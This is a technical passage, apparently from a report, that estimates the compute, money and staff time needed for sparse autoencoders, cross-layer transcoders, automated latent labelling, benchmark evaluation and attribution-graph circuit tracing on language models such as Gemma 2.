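$$\frac{40nd^2}{12ndB} \approx \frac{3.3\,d}{B}$$

On Gemma 2 2B with batches of 4,096 tokens, Muon would nearly triple the dictionary's compute per step, so a fivefold reduction in steps would save only about 40% of that compute. With batches of 131,072 tokens, Muon would add only 6% per step.

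*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports a much larger reduction in training updates. Its method adjusts updates to the geometry of the problem, and after 1,000 updates it recovered the known features better than two ordinary variants did after 100,000. The test used artificial data, and running time may not fall by the same factor.

A simpler way to save compute is to train on fewer tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. However, for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million closely matched those of the 500-million-token version. Some mismatch would remain at any token budget, because changing the random seed also changes the latents.

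The experiment kept between 1% and 10% of the activations in each buffer, but Gemma still had to process the text that produced the discarded ones. Running Gemma takes most of the compute when the SAE is narrow, so discarding activations saves little in that case. A team gets the full saving only if it also stops the subject model early.

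## Labelling and evaluating millions of latents

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered latents with no indication of what each one responds to. A cheap language model can describe a million latents and test the descriptions for about $2,300, or 0.23 cents per latent. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that is around ten times the cost of training a million-latent SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Comparing dictionaries can also take more compute than training them.

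### How automatic labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that many later projects use. It first runs text (10 million tokens in the paper) through the subject model and the dictionary, recording where each latent is active. *CLT-Forge* does this step in a single pass. Each worker holds part of the encoder, updates a list of its latents' strongest examples on the chip, and writes the results to its own database. The library merges the databases at the end.

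Finding text that activates each latent requires only forward passes. For an SAE with a million latents halfway through Gemma 2 2B, processing 10 million tokens would take about three minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation. But rare latents need far more text. Of the 131,000 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated on the sample that Paulo and colleagues used, but only 1% stayed inactive on text closer to the SAE's training data. To find 40 examples of a latent that activates once in 100 million tokens, a team would have to process about 4 billion tokens, which would take around 19 H100-hours.

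Next, a language model reads the examples and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Using only the strongest examples produced specific descriptions that missed weaker activations. If the strongest examples for a "Texas" latent all mentioned Houston, the label might be "Houston". Sampling from the whole range of strengths covered more cases but sometimes made the descriptions too vague.

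The last step tests the description on new text. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, the older method, it predicts the latent's strength at every token, which takes at least five times as many input tokens as detection or fuzzing.

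These tests suit latents that respond to something in the text, but a "say a capital" latent may be easier to describe by what it makes the model write. So Paulo and colleagues also tried strengthening a latent and checking whether its description matched the resulting text. Latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score doesn't always mean a latent is meaningless.

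### What a label costs

If a model charges $p_{\text{in}}$ per token read and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token written, a latent costs

$$c = p_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{out}}$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which presents a labelling method for CLTs, reports about 4,000 tokens read and 200 written for a description based on 40 examples. Detection on 100 passages adds 17,000 read and 240 written, according to Paulo and colleagues. That makes 21,000 tokens read and 440 written per latent.

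In September 2026, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). In November, the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and the top model cost $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The table applies the formula to these prices. The 2024 rows combine the detection costs that Paulo and colleagues reported with calculated description costs.

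| Model and date of price | Describe 1 million latents | Describe and score 1 million | Describe and score 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | $1,400 | $7,300 | $220,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | $15,000 | $70,000 | $2.1 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | $500 | $2,300 | $70,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | $10,000 | $46,000 | $1.4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | $40,000 | $186,000 | $5.6 million |

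(Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents at only $200, which seems too low. At the price their scoring costs imply for Llama, the example passages alone would cost about $435.)

Scoring accounts for nearly 80% of the estimated cost at the 2026 prices. Its share was about 90% in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which reports spending about $50 on 540 latents with the same pipeline, $5 on descriptions and $45 on scores.

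Much of the scoring prompt is the same from one call to the next, and providers charge less for repeated text. Sol's price for repeated text is $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2. If all 11,900 reusable tokens in detection got this discount, describing and scoring a million latents with Sol would cost about $24,000 instead of $46,000. Letting the model reason at length would raise the cost by $10,000 for every extra 1,000 tokens written per latent. Paulo and colleagues found that asking Llama to reason step by step did not significantly improve its descriptions.

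A more elaborate method has a language model test and revise its own descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that makes 13 calls and uses about 17,000 tokens per latent. With GPT-4o mini, it costs $0.006 per latent, 34 times as much as a single attempt. The cost is trivial for the few hundred latents in a graph but reaches $180,000 for 30 million.

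### How much falling prices help

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. The cost falls faster just after a model first reaches that score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

Labelling should benefit from falling model prices, because it doesn't seem to need the best model available. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to descriptions written by a person. Yet Luna is only about three times cheaper than Llama was in 2024, whereas at the average rate prices would fall 169-fold in two years.

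One reason is that Luna is much more capable than the job requires. Another is probably that about 90% of Luna's bill is for input tokens. A better model may solve a science problem with less written reasoning, but it still has to read the same 21,000 tokens to label a latent. So labelling costs will probably fall more slowly than Epoch AI's average. But even if they fall 4.7-fold per year, the $46,000 bill for Sol would be under $10,000 a year later, so a team that doesn't need every label now has a good reason to wait.

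A small open model on rented chips is already cheaper. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 H100-hours, or $600, to describe and score a million latents at 40% utilisation. However, Paulo and colleagues found that smaller models wrote worse descriptions and that smaller scoring models gave lower scores.

### Scores for individual latents are noisy

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much label scores change when the latent stays the same and the pipeline changes. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model writing the description and the description's wording, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. Comparing label scores from two papers is therefore not a good way to compare their SAEs.

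Average detection scores on Pythia were fairly stable, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text, but scores for individual latents were not stable from one draw of examples to another. Only 18% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia, and 7% on Apertus, reflected lasting differences between latents. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another little more than would be expected by chance.

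Averaging several draws makes a score more reliable. If a single draw has reliability $r$, the average of $m$ draws has reliability

$$r_m = \frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Reaching 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good, would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. This would raise the cost of scoring a million latents with Luna from $1,800 to between $25,000 and $73,000.

This may overstate the problem for a normal pipeline. The experiments used only 320,000 tokens from each source, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, which must have left many latents with few examples. But discarding a latent because of one low score would still be unwise.

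Detection looks like a better default test than fuzzing, and it's about 13% cheaper. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every kind of variation, including rewording of the description, which hardly affected detection. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection, but this was based on 81 descriptions.

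### When evaluation takes more compute than training

A team choosing between two dictionaries usually wants benchmark scores as well as labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks. Chanin trained sixteen SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, four of them on 1.5 billion tokens each and twelve on 300 million each. Training took about 84 H100-hours, and the evaluations took 500 to 650 H100-hours.

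Evaluation took so long because Chanin ran six sets of tests on each of 244 checkpoints to see how scores changed during training. The tests averaged 2 to 2.7 H100-hours per checkpoint. Evaluating only the 16 finished SAEs would have taken 33 to 43 H100-hours, about half the training time.

Most of these tests take about the same time however long the SAE was trained. One evaluation took nearly as long as the 3 hours needed to train an SAE on 300 million tokens, but that time would be negligible next to the 4,900 GPU-hours used to train the Qwen3-8B-Base CLT. Evaluation time therefore matters mainly to groups that train many small dictionaries, including most groups testing new designs. The cost of labelling, by contrast, grows with the number of latents. Describing and scoring all 1.2 million latents in the Qwen CLT would cost about $2,700 with Luna or $55,000 with Sol, compared with about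 $12,000 for training at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

### What the benchmarks measure

Two of the tests, sparse probing (five datasets) and sae-probes (113 datasets), check whether a few latents are enough to classify text, for example by language or by a person's profession. Autointerp applies the labelling pipeline to 1,000 random latents. RAVEL checks whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering other facts about it.

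The remaining two measure how removing latents affects a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as text in which every doctor is male, and tests whether removing the latents most associated with gender eliminates the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one profession and tests whether classifiers for other professions still work.

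Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each can show a real difference.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Improves |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | Improves |
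| RAVEL, leaving other facts unchanged | 0.706 | 0.004 | Improves |
| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.016 | Improves |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | Gets worse for two of four SAEs |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 | Gets worse for all four SAEs |

A single TPP run with 50 latents removed is nearly all noise, since the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Chanin tested SCR and TPP by training SAEs on artificial data with known features, so he could measure how well each SAE had recovered them. At the standard setting, TPP scores had practically no correlation with actual recovery, and SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends against using either metric. Sparse probing did much better, although it gave near-perfect scores to SAEs that were far from perfect.

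The better tests don't check the decoder, which circuit tracing relies on. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder vectors among its latents, its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp stayed the same, because these tests use only the encoder. An attribution graph built with the shuffled decoder would be meaningless, so anyone using these tests should also report reconstruction error.

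### What unreliable benchmarks cost

Running a noisy test five times per SAE reduces the smallest difference it can reliably detect by a factor of about 2.7, but evaluating all 244 checkpoints this way would take 2,500 to 3,250 H100-hours.

Even this doesn't remove the randomness of training. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, differing in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions: the four reconstruction measures, two sae-probes scores and one from RAVEL. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. A group that trained each version once would probably have picked a winner by luck.

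Comparing two such designs with three seeds each takes about 18 H100-hours of training and 12 to 16 of evaluation, which most groups can manage. The same comparison for two designs of the Qwen CLT would take over 29,000 GPU-hours, so small differences between large CLTs are likely to remain uncertain.

The most useful measures are among the fastest to run. The reconstruction measures and sae-probes take 5 to 15 minutes each once the subject model's activations are cached, while SCR and TPP take 20 to 40 minutes each. Leaving out SCR and TPP would have saved Chanin about 160 to 325 H100-hours.

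### Labelling fewer latents

A team that only wants to know how interpretable a dictionary is on average can label a sample. In Chanin's tests, the average score over 1,000 random latents varied by about 0.004 between runs. A sample of that size costs about $2 with Luna or $46 with Sol. The average from a sample of 100 should still be accurate to within a few hundredths.

For circuit tracing, a team can build the graph first and then label only the latents that matter in it. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports that a prompt activates an average of 4,188 latents in a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 in one for Gemma 2 2B. At the paper's figure of $0.0235 per latent, labelling all of them costs about $98 per prompt for Llama and $122 for Gemma. Labelling only the 100 most influential latents costs $2.35.

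If each graph needs 100 new labels, a team would have to build 10,000 graphs to label every latent in a dictionary of a million. The real number is higher, because common latents turn up in many graphs and need only one label. Few teams will build that many, but the users of a public website such as Neuronpedia might, so labelling a popular dictionary in full can make sense there.

Another approach is to predict which latents are worth labelling. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on a model of protein structure by keeping only latents that are stable across dictionaries. The filter would cut the cost of judging 2,048 latents from about $420 to $43. But it requires more than one dictionary, and the reported costs imply that, in a test on 141 latents, it found only 9 of the 17 that were interpretable. For language models, a better first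 filter might be an embedding test, which uses a small model to compare descriptions with passages. Paulo and colleagues put its cost at $50 per 100,000 latents. Its results agree only weakly with human ratings, so it can be used to pick out latents for a second look but shouldn't be used to decide which to discard.

The cheapest way to label latents is to reuse published labels. Paulo and colleagues released their descriptions for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B through Neuronpedia. Such labels apply only to the dictionary they were made for. Chanin cites earlier work in which only about 30% of latents reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE with a different seed, so a group that trains its own dictionary has to label most of its latents from scratch.

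## Building and reading an attribution graph

Once a team has a dictionary, building the graph for a short prompt should take one chip only seconds of arithmetic, but reading it may take a researcher an hour or two, so staff time is the main cost of this stage for short prompts. For long prompts, the computation and the size of the graph both grow with the square of the prompt's length.

### One backward pass per node

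The method that Ameisen and colleagues use has five steps.

1. Run the prompt through the subject model and save each MLP block's input and output, the attention patterns, and the normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each block reads it).
2. Apply the dictionary to the MLP inputs to find the active latents, and add an error node for each layer and token.
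3. Hold the attention patterns, normalisation factors and errors fixed. On this prompt, the dictionary's imitation now gives exactly the same output as the subject model, and the direct effect of one latent on another is linear.
4. Choose one latent or candidate output token as the target and run a backward pass from it. The gradient travels back along the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns to every earlier layer and token. It stops at the MLP blocks, because the latents stand in for them.
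5. Multiply the gradient by the decoder vectors of the active latents it reaches. This gives all the target's incoming edges at once. Then move on to the next target.

The strength of the edge from a latent $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} v_s^{\ell} \cdot g_t^{\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of latent $s$, $v_s^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $g_t^{\ell}$ is the gradient from $t$ at that layer, at the token where $s$ is active. The sum runs from the layer of $s$ to the layer just before $t$. A PLT latent writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term.

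In the Dallas prompt, the target might be a "say Austin" latent at the last token. The backward pass starts from that latent's encoder vector and follows the attention patterns back to the token "Dallas". If a "Texas" latent at that token has a decoder vector that points in the same direction as the arriving gradient, the edge between the two latents is strong.

An older approach switches off each active latent in turn and reruns the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that this takes a lot of compute even for small models. Like the backward-pass method, it needs about one pass per latent, but each pass measures only that latent's total effect on the output, whereas a backward pass gives all the edges into a latent.

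### Why long prompts are hard

Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens with $k$ active latents each, and the subject model has $P$ parameters. A backward pass costs at most about $2P$ FLOPs per token, because it doesn't need gradients for the model's weights. With one pass for each of the $kn$ latents, the total is at most

$$kn \times 2Pn = 2Pkn^2$$

The compute needed to build a graph grows with $n^2$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, because a longer prompt has more active latents and also increases the compute per pass. Ameisen and colleagues describe the cost as linear in the number of active latents, which is correct when the prompt length is fixed. The table of edges also grows with $n^2$, since it has $(kn)^2$ entries.

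The next table applies these formulas to Gemma 2 2B with 300 active latents per token. The times are for one H100 at 40% utilisation.

| Tokens | Active latents | Entries in the edge table | Size at 4 bytes per entry | Backward passes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15,000 | 225 million | 0.9 GB | 8 seconds |
| 500 | 150,000 | 22.5 billion | 90 GB | 13 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1.5 million | 2.25 trillion | 9 TB | 21 hours |

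The times are upper limits because the gradient bypasses the MLP blocks, which hold about four-fifths of the 2 billion parameters in Gemma's layers. Edges also run only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards in the text, so about 55 million of the 225 million entries in the edge table can be nonzero.

Building an attribution graph for 5,000 tokens takes about 21 H100-hours, which is affordable at about $53 ($2.50 per hour). Memory is a bigger problem, since the possible edges alone would take more than 2 TB. A person also has to interpret the graph.

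### Pruning the graph

Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge by its absolute value and divide by the total coming into the target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $M$ is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

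where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, if a "Texas" latent supplies 40% of the input to a "say Austin" latent, which supplies half the input to the output "Austin", the path contributes $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ to the influence of "Texas" on the answer. $B$ adds up all such paths.

The program ranks the nodes by influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target node's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. In the 50-token example, roughly 1,500 nodes and 110,000 edges would remain.

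Pruning needs little computation. The graph has no loops, so the series ends after about as many terms as the model has layers. A program can therefore compute each node's influence on the output by repeatedly multiplying one vector by $M$, without inverting the full matrix.

The choice of thresholds is subjective, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. For one prompt about an acronym, an 80% threshold kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. A 95% threshold raised the score to 0.87 but kept 236 nodes. Ranking by influence seems sensible. In tests on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect of switching off a latent better than the latent's activity or its direct edge to the output did.

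Pruning a finished graph doesn't save any backward passes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph adaptively. They start with the output and find its incoming edges, then estimate which unexplored nodes have the most influence and run backward passes from those. They repeat the last two steps until they have explored a chosen number of nodes. Until a node is explored, they treat it as an error.

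If the program explores $m$ nodes, the cost falls to

$$m \times 2Pn$$

which grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Exploring 7,500 nodes of the graph for 5,000 tokens would take about six minutes instead of 21 hours. The program would still have to record incoming edges from up to 1.5 million sources, which take 45 GB at 4 bytes each unless it discards the weak ones as it goes.

However, 7,500 nodes is only 1.5 per token. That may be enough if the answer depends on a few parts of the text, but it may be far too few if the computation is spread over the whole text. Lindsey and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2025.

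A coarser graph can be searched with only one forward pass. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads, MLP blocks and residual connections as edges, without a dictionary. The graph still has about 5 million edges for 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. The search starts at the last token and repeatedly adds the strongest edge it can reach.

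In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the graph's edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability. However, the texts averaged only 40 words.

### Memory and running time

The open library that Hanna and colleagues built can trace Gemma 2 2B on a chip with 15 GB of memory, such as the free ones on Google Colab. They recommend up to 40 GB for larger models and support models with up to 14 billion parameters.

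These requirements are low because the library keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads only those for active latents. The decoder vectors of the CLT with 2.5 million latents for Gemma 2 2B take up about 156 GB at 16 bits, by the parameter formula for CLTs. The vectors for 15,000 active latents take up less than 1 GB, so a chip with too little memory to train this CLT can still use it.

A later PyPI listing for *circuit-tracer* includes transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Using them requires an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory. The 27B model's weights alone take 54 GB at 16 bits, so it needs a chip with much more memory than the 2B model does.

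By default, the package explores at most 7,500 latents and runs 256 backward passes at a time. The 50-token example would therefore take about 30 batches instead of the 59 needed for all 15,000 latents. A smaller chip can use smaller batches, but the run takes longer.

Nobody seems to have published measured running times by model size. Some evidence suggests that graphs take longer to build than the formula predicts. Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because of the computation required, and Zhuo and colleagues called 100 prompts a substantial evaluation. For prompts of 100 tokens on Qwen3-8B-Base, the formula gives at most two minutes per graph on an H100 at 40% utilisation, or 14 hours for the 400 graphs needed to compare four dictionaries. Either their prompts were much longer or their software ran well below that speed. A team planning thousands of graphs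 should time a few at the prompt length it intends to use.

### What it costs to explain attention

An ordinary graph shows that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, to which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph shows that the model copied "B" from the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that computation determined the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

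Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of tokens. If latents describe the residual stream at both tokens, the score splits into one term for each pair of latents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

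Latent $i$ is active at the token doing the attending, latent $j$ is active at the token it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ comes from the head's weights. In the multiple-choice example, the largest terms involved "correct answer" latents on the correct option.

If 100 latents are active at each token and layer (an assumed figure), every head has 10,000 terms for each pair of tokens. For a 50-token prompt on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of 8 heads, that makes 2.7 billion terms, nearly 50 times the number of possible edges in the ordinary graph. A team can avoid computing them all by first finding the heads that matter and expanding only their scores.

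Finding those heads is difficult with transcoders. An edge between latents ten layers apart can pass through any of 8 heads or the residual connection at each layer, which gives $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues solved this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path within an edge then passes through at most one head, although several heads in the same layer can still contribute to the edge.

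Training the SAEs takes about as much compute as training a set of PLTs with the same width. But the SAEs replace the transcoders in the graph, so a team that has already trained a CLT can't reuse it. The method also no longer treats MLP blocks as linear, so edges through them may hold only for the prompt being traced. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs that keep a replacement for each MLP block and add latents for attention, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

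Testing an explanation also becomes harder. For a prompt that ends by repeating "Aunt", where the correct next word is "Sally", researchers had to alter 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from those heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted other common names for aunts, which supported the explanation.

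OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, replaces both the MLP blocks and the attention layers. Its complete replacement models combine transcoders with Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), a Lorsa layer has many more heads than the original, with only a few active on each token, and each head adds $4d$ parameters. A transcoder latent has $2d$, so adding as many Lorsa heads as there are latents would triple the number of parameters to train. Lorsa also takes in several tokens at once, so its training data must keep each text's tokens in order instead of shuffling them individually, as is usual.

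*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that people can generate these graphs on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show which pairs of latents led a Lorsa head to attend from one token to another. Their quality on larger models and the training cost are unknown.

### How long a person needs

Reading a graph means labelling its latents, grouping those that play the same role, and testing the resulting explanation on the subject model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's work, that a full annotation takes one to two researcher-hours.

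About one graph in four was useful to Anthropic's team, so each useful graph would take four to eight hours of staff time. At an assumed $60 an hour, that costs $240 to $480, compared with about 2 cents to build four short graphs at the speed calculated above. The true cost may be lower because researchers can abandon unpromising graphs early, or higher because the estimate excludes the tests that follow annotation.

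Labelling is hardest in the middle layers, where latents tend to be more abstract. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled latents when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they labelled a latent as being for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

Grouping is necessary because a dictionary often splits one concept among many latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent active on all of them, and the latents became more specific as the CLT got larger. A group made for one prompt may therefore be incomplete for the next, so the grouping has to be redone. The researchers also tried grouping latents automatically by their decoder vectors or edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

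Some questions can't be answered from a graph, however long someone studies it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused. In other cases, the explanation depends on a latent that stayed inactive. Claude has "can't answer" latents that known names suppress, and an ordinary graph omits them because it includes only active latents. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", a comparison that requires at least two graphs.

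### Testing the account

The tests take very little compute. Two hundred runs of a 50-token prompt through Gemma 2 2B, with different strengths and ranges of layers, take about a tenth of a second on an H100 at 40% utilisation. Choosing the settings and interpreting the results take longer.

Hanna and colleagues changed Gemma 2 2B's answer for Dallas from Austin to Sacramento by multiplying the "Texas" latents by −4 and setting the "California" latents to ten times their original activity, in layers 16 to 21. These are large changes, but Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal values, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the effects look stronger than if they had chosen the range in advance.

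A successful test can also be weaker evidence than it seems. With attention held fixed, suppressing one latent almost has to weaken the latents it feeds directly, because the graph's edges come from the same calculation. Effects further downstream are more informative. In the Dallas prompt, suppressing "Dallas" both weakens "Texas" and changes the answer, and the changed answer is the stronger evidence.

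### Letting a language model read the graph

Patel and colleagues automated the grouping step with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model describes each latent from five example texts and the tokens the latent promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential latents, and merges or drops groups that don't help. On Gemma 2 2B, this cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one with about 585. At November 2026 prices, the much stronger GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $3.60 for the larger graph, far less than paying a researcher for an hour.

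Automatic groups of latents were compared with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, another model was given a description of a group and had to pick the one latent out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% to 83% of the time with automatic groups similar in size to the human-made ones, and 67% of the time with the human-made groups. When it had to pick out texts that activate a group, it scored about 82% with both kinds.

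The first result probably overstates the advantage of automation. People sometimes group latents by their role in one prompt, even if their descriptions differ. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group, for example, includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A test based on descriptions would give this group a lower score, even though the group may represent the mechanism better.

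On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed latents that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely. The success rate is high, but researchers already knew about this mechanism. Only one graph lacked the step, so the test also can't measure how often the pipeline would report a step that isn't there.

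The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the steps that earlier work had found. It doesn't use the edges of the graph, or the layer and token of each latent, so it can't distinguish latents that have similar descriptions but different roles.

*ADAG* uses more of this information. It groups nodes by which input tokens activate them and which output tokens they promote, averaged over a set of related prompts, and then has language models write and score the descriptions. The nodes are the subject model's own neurons, so no dictionary is needed. On the capitals task, scores measured how well a model could predict a group's behaviour from its description. Human and automatic descriptions scored about the same for inputs, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77, but the automatic ones did better for outputs, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. A person still has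 to choose the prompts and the number of groups.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents another method, which groups latents by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Its evidence also comes from short factual prompts given to Gemma 2 2B.

Automation may be most useful for choosing which graphs a person should review. Patel and colleagues built and annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, which would have cost around $50 at 5 cents each. They had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were, then reviewed ten by hand and found two interesting. In one, Gemma was completing "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were already active although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned ahead.

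Two out of ten is no better than the quarter of prompts that worked for Anthropic, but these sentences came from ordinary text rather than from a researcher choosing prompts that might be revealing. Reading all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Nobody checked a sample of the other 990, so it is unclear how many interesting graphs the filter rejected.

These systems label and group nodes, but people still choose the questions and decide which further tests would answer them. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed automating the full cycle with AI agents as an open problem. There seems to be no published success rate for an agent that performs the full cycle on attribution graphs.

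## The whole bill for a frontier-size model

Renting the chips to train one large cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a model with 671 billion parameters would cost about $1.1 million at 50% utilisation, and $5 million to $8 million at the speeds open projects have achieved. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a single layer of the same model would cost a few thousand dollars. These are estimates because the few teams known to have trained dictionaries on models this large haven't said what they paid.

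### What Gemma Scope took

The best published total is for Gemma Scope, whose SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. In the release announcement, they put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for distillation labels (a larger model's predictions, from which Gemma learned).

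OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. By the 6-FLOP rule, the two statements agree:

$$0.20 \times 6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{22}$$
$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{22}$$

A third check uses the published list of widths, layers and token counts. The list has 431 combinations of model, location and width, and training one SAE for each would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. The team trained SAEs at several sparsity levels and released more than 2,000, nearly five per combination, which brings the total to about $5.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Running Gemma to produce the activations adds less than $10^{21}$.

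Of the 431 combinations, the six with a million latents account for about 30% of the compute. The SAEs with 131,072 latents at every location in Gemma 2 9B account for nearly half.

At 50% utilisation, $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs would take about 34,000 H100-hours. That utilisation is a fair assumption for single-layer SAEs, since Lieberum and colleagues report 50.8% for one of theirs on Google's own chips. At late-2026 rental prices, the whole suite would cost about $100,000, or $20,000 with one sparsity level instead of five.

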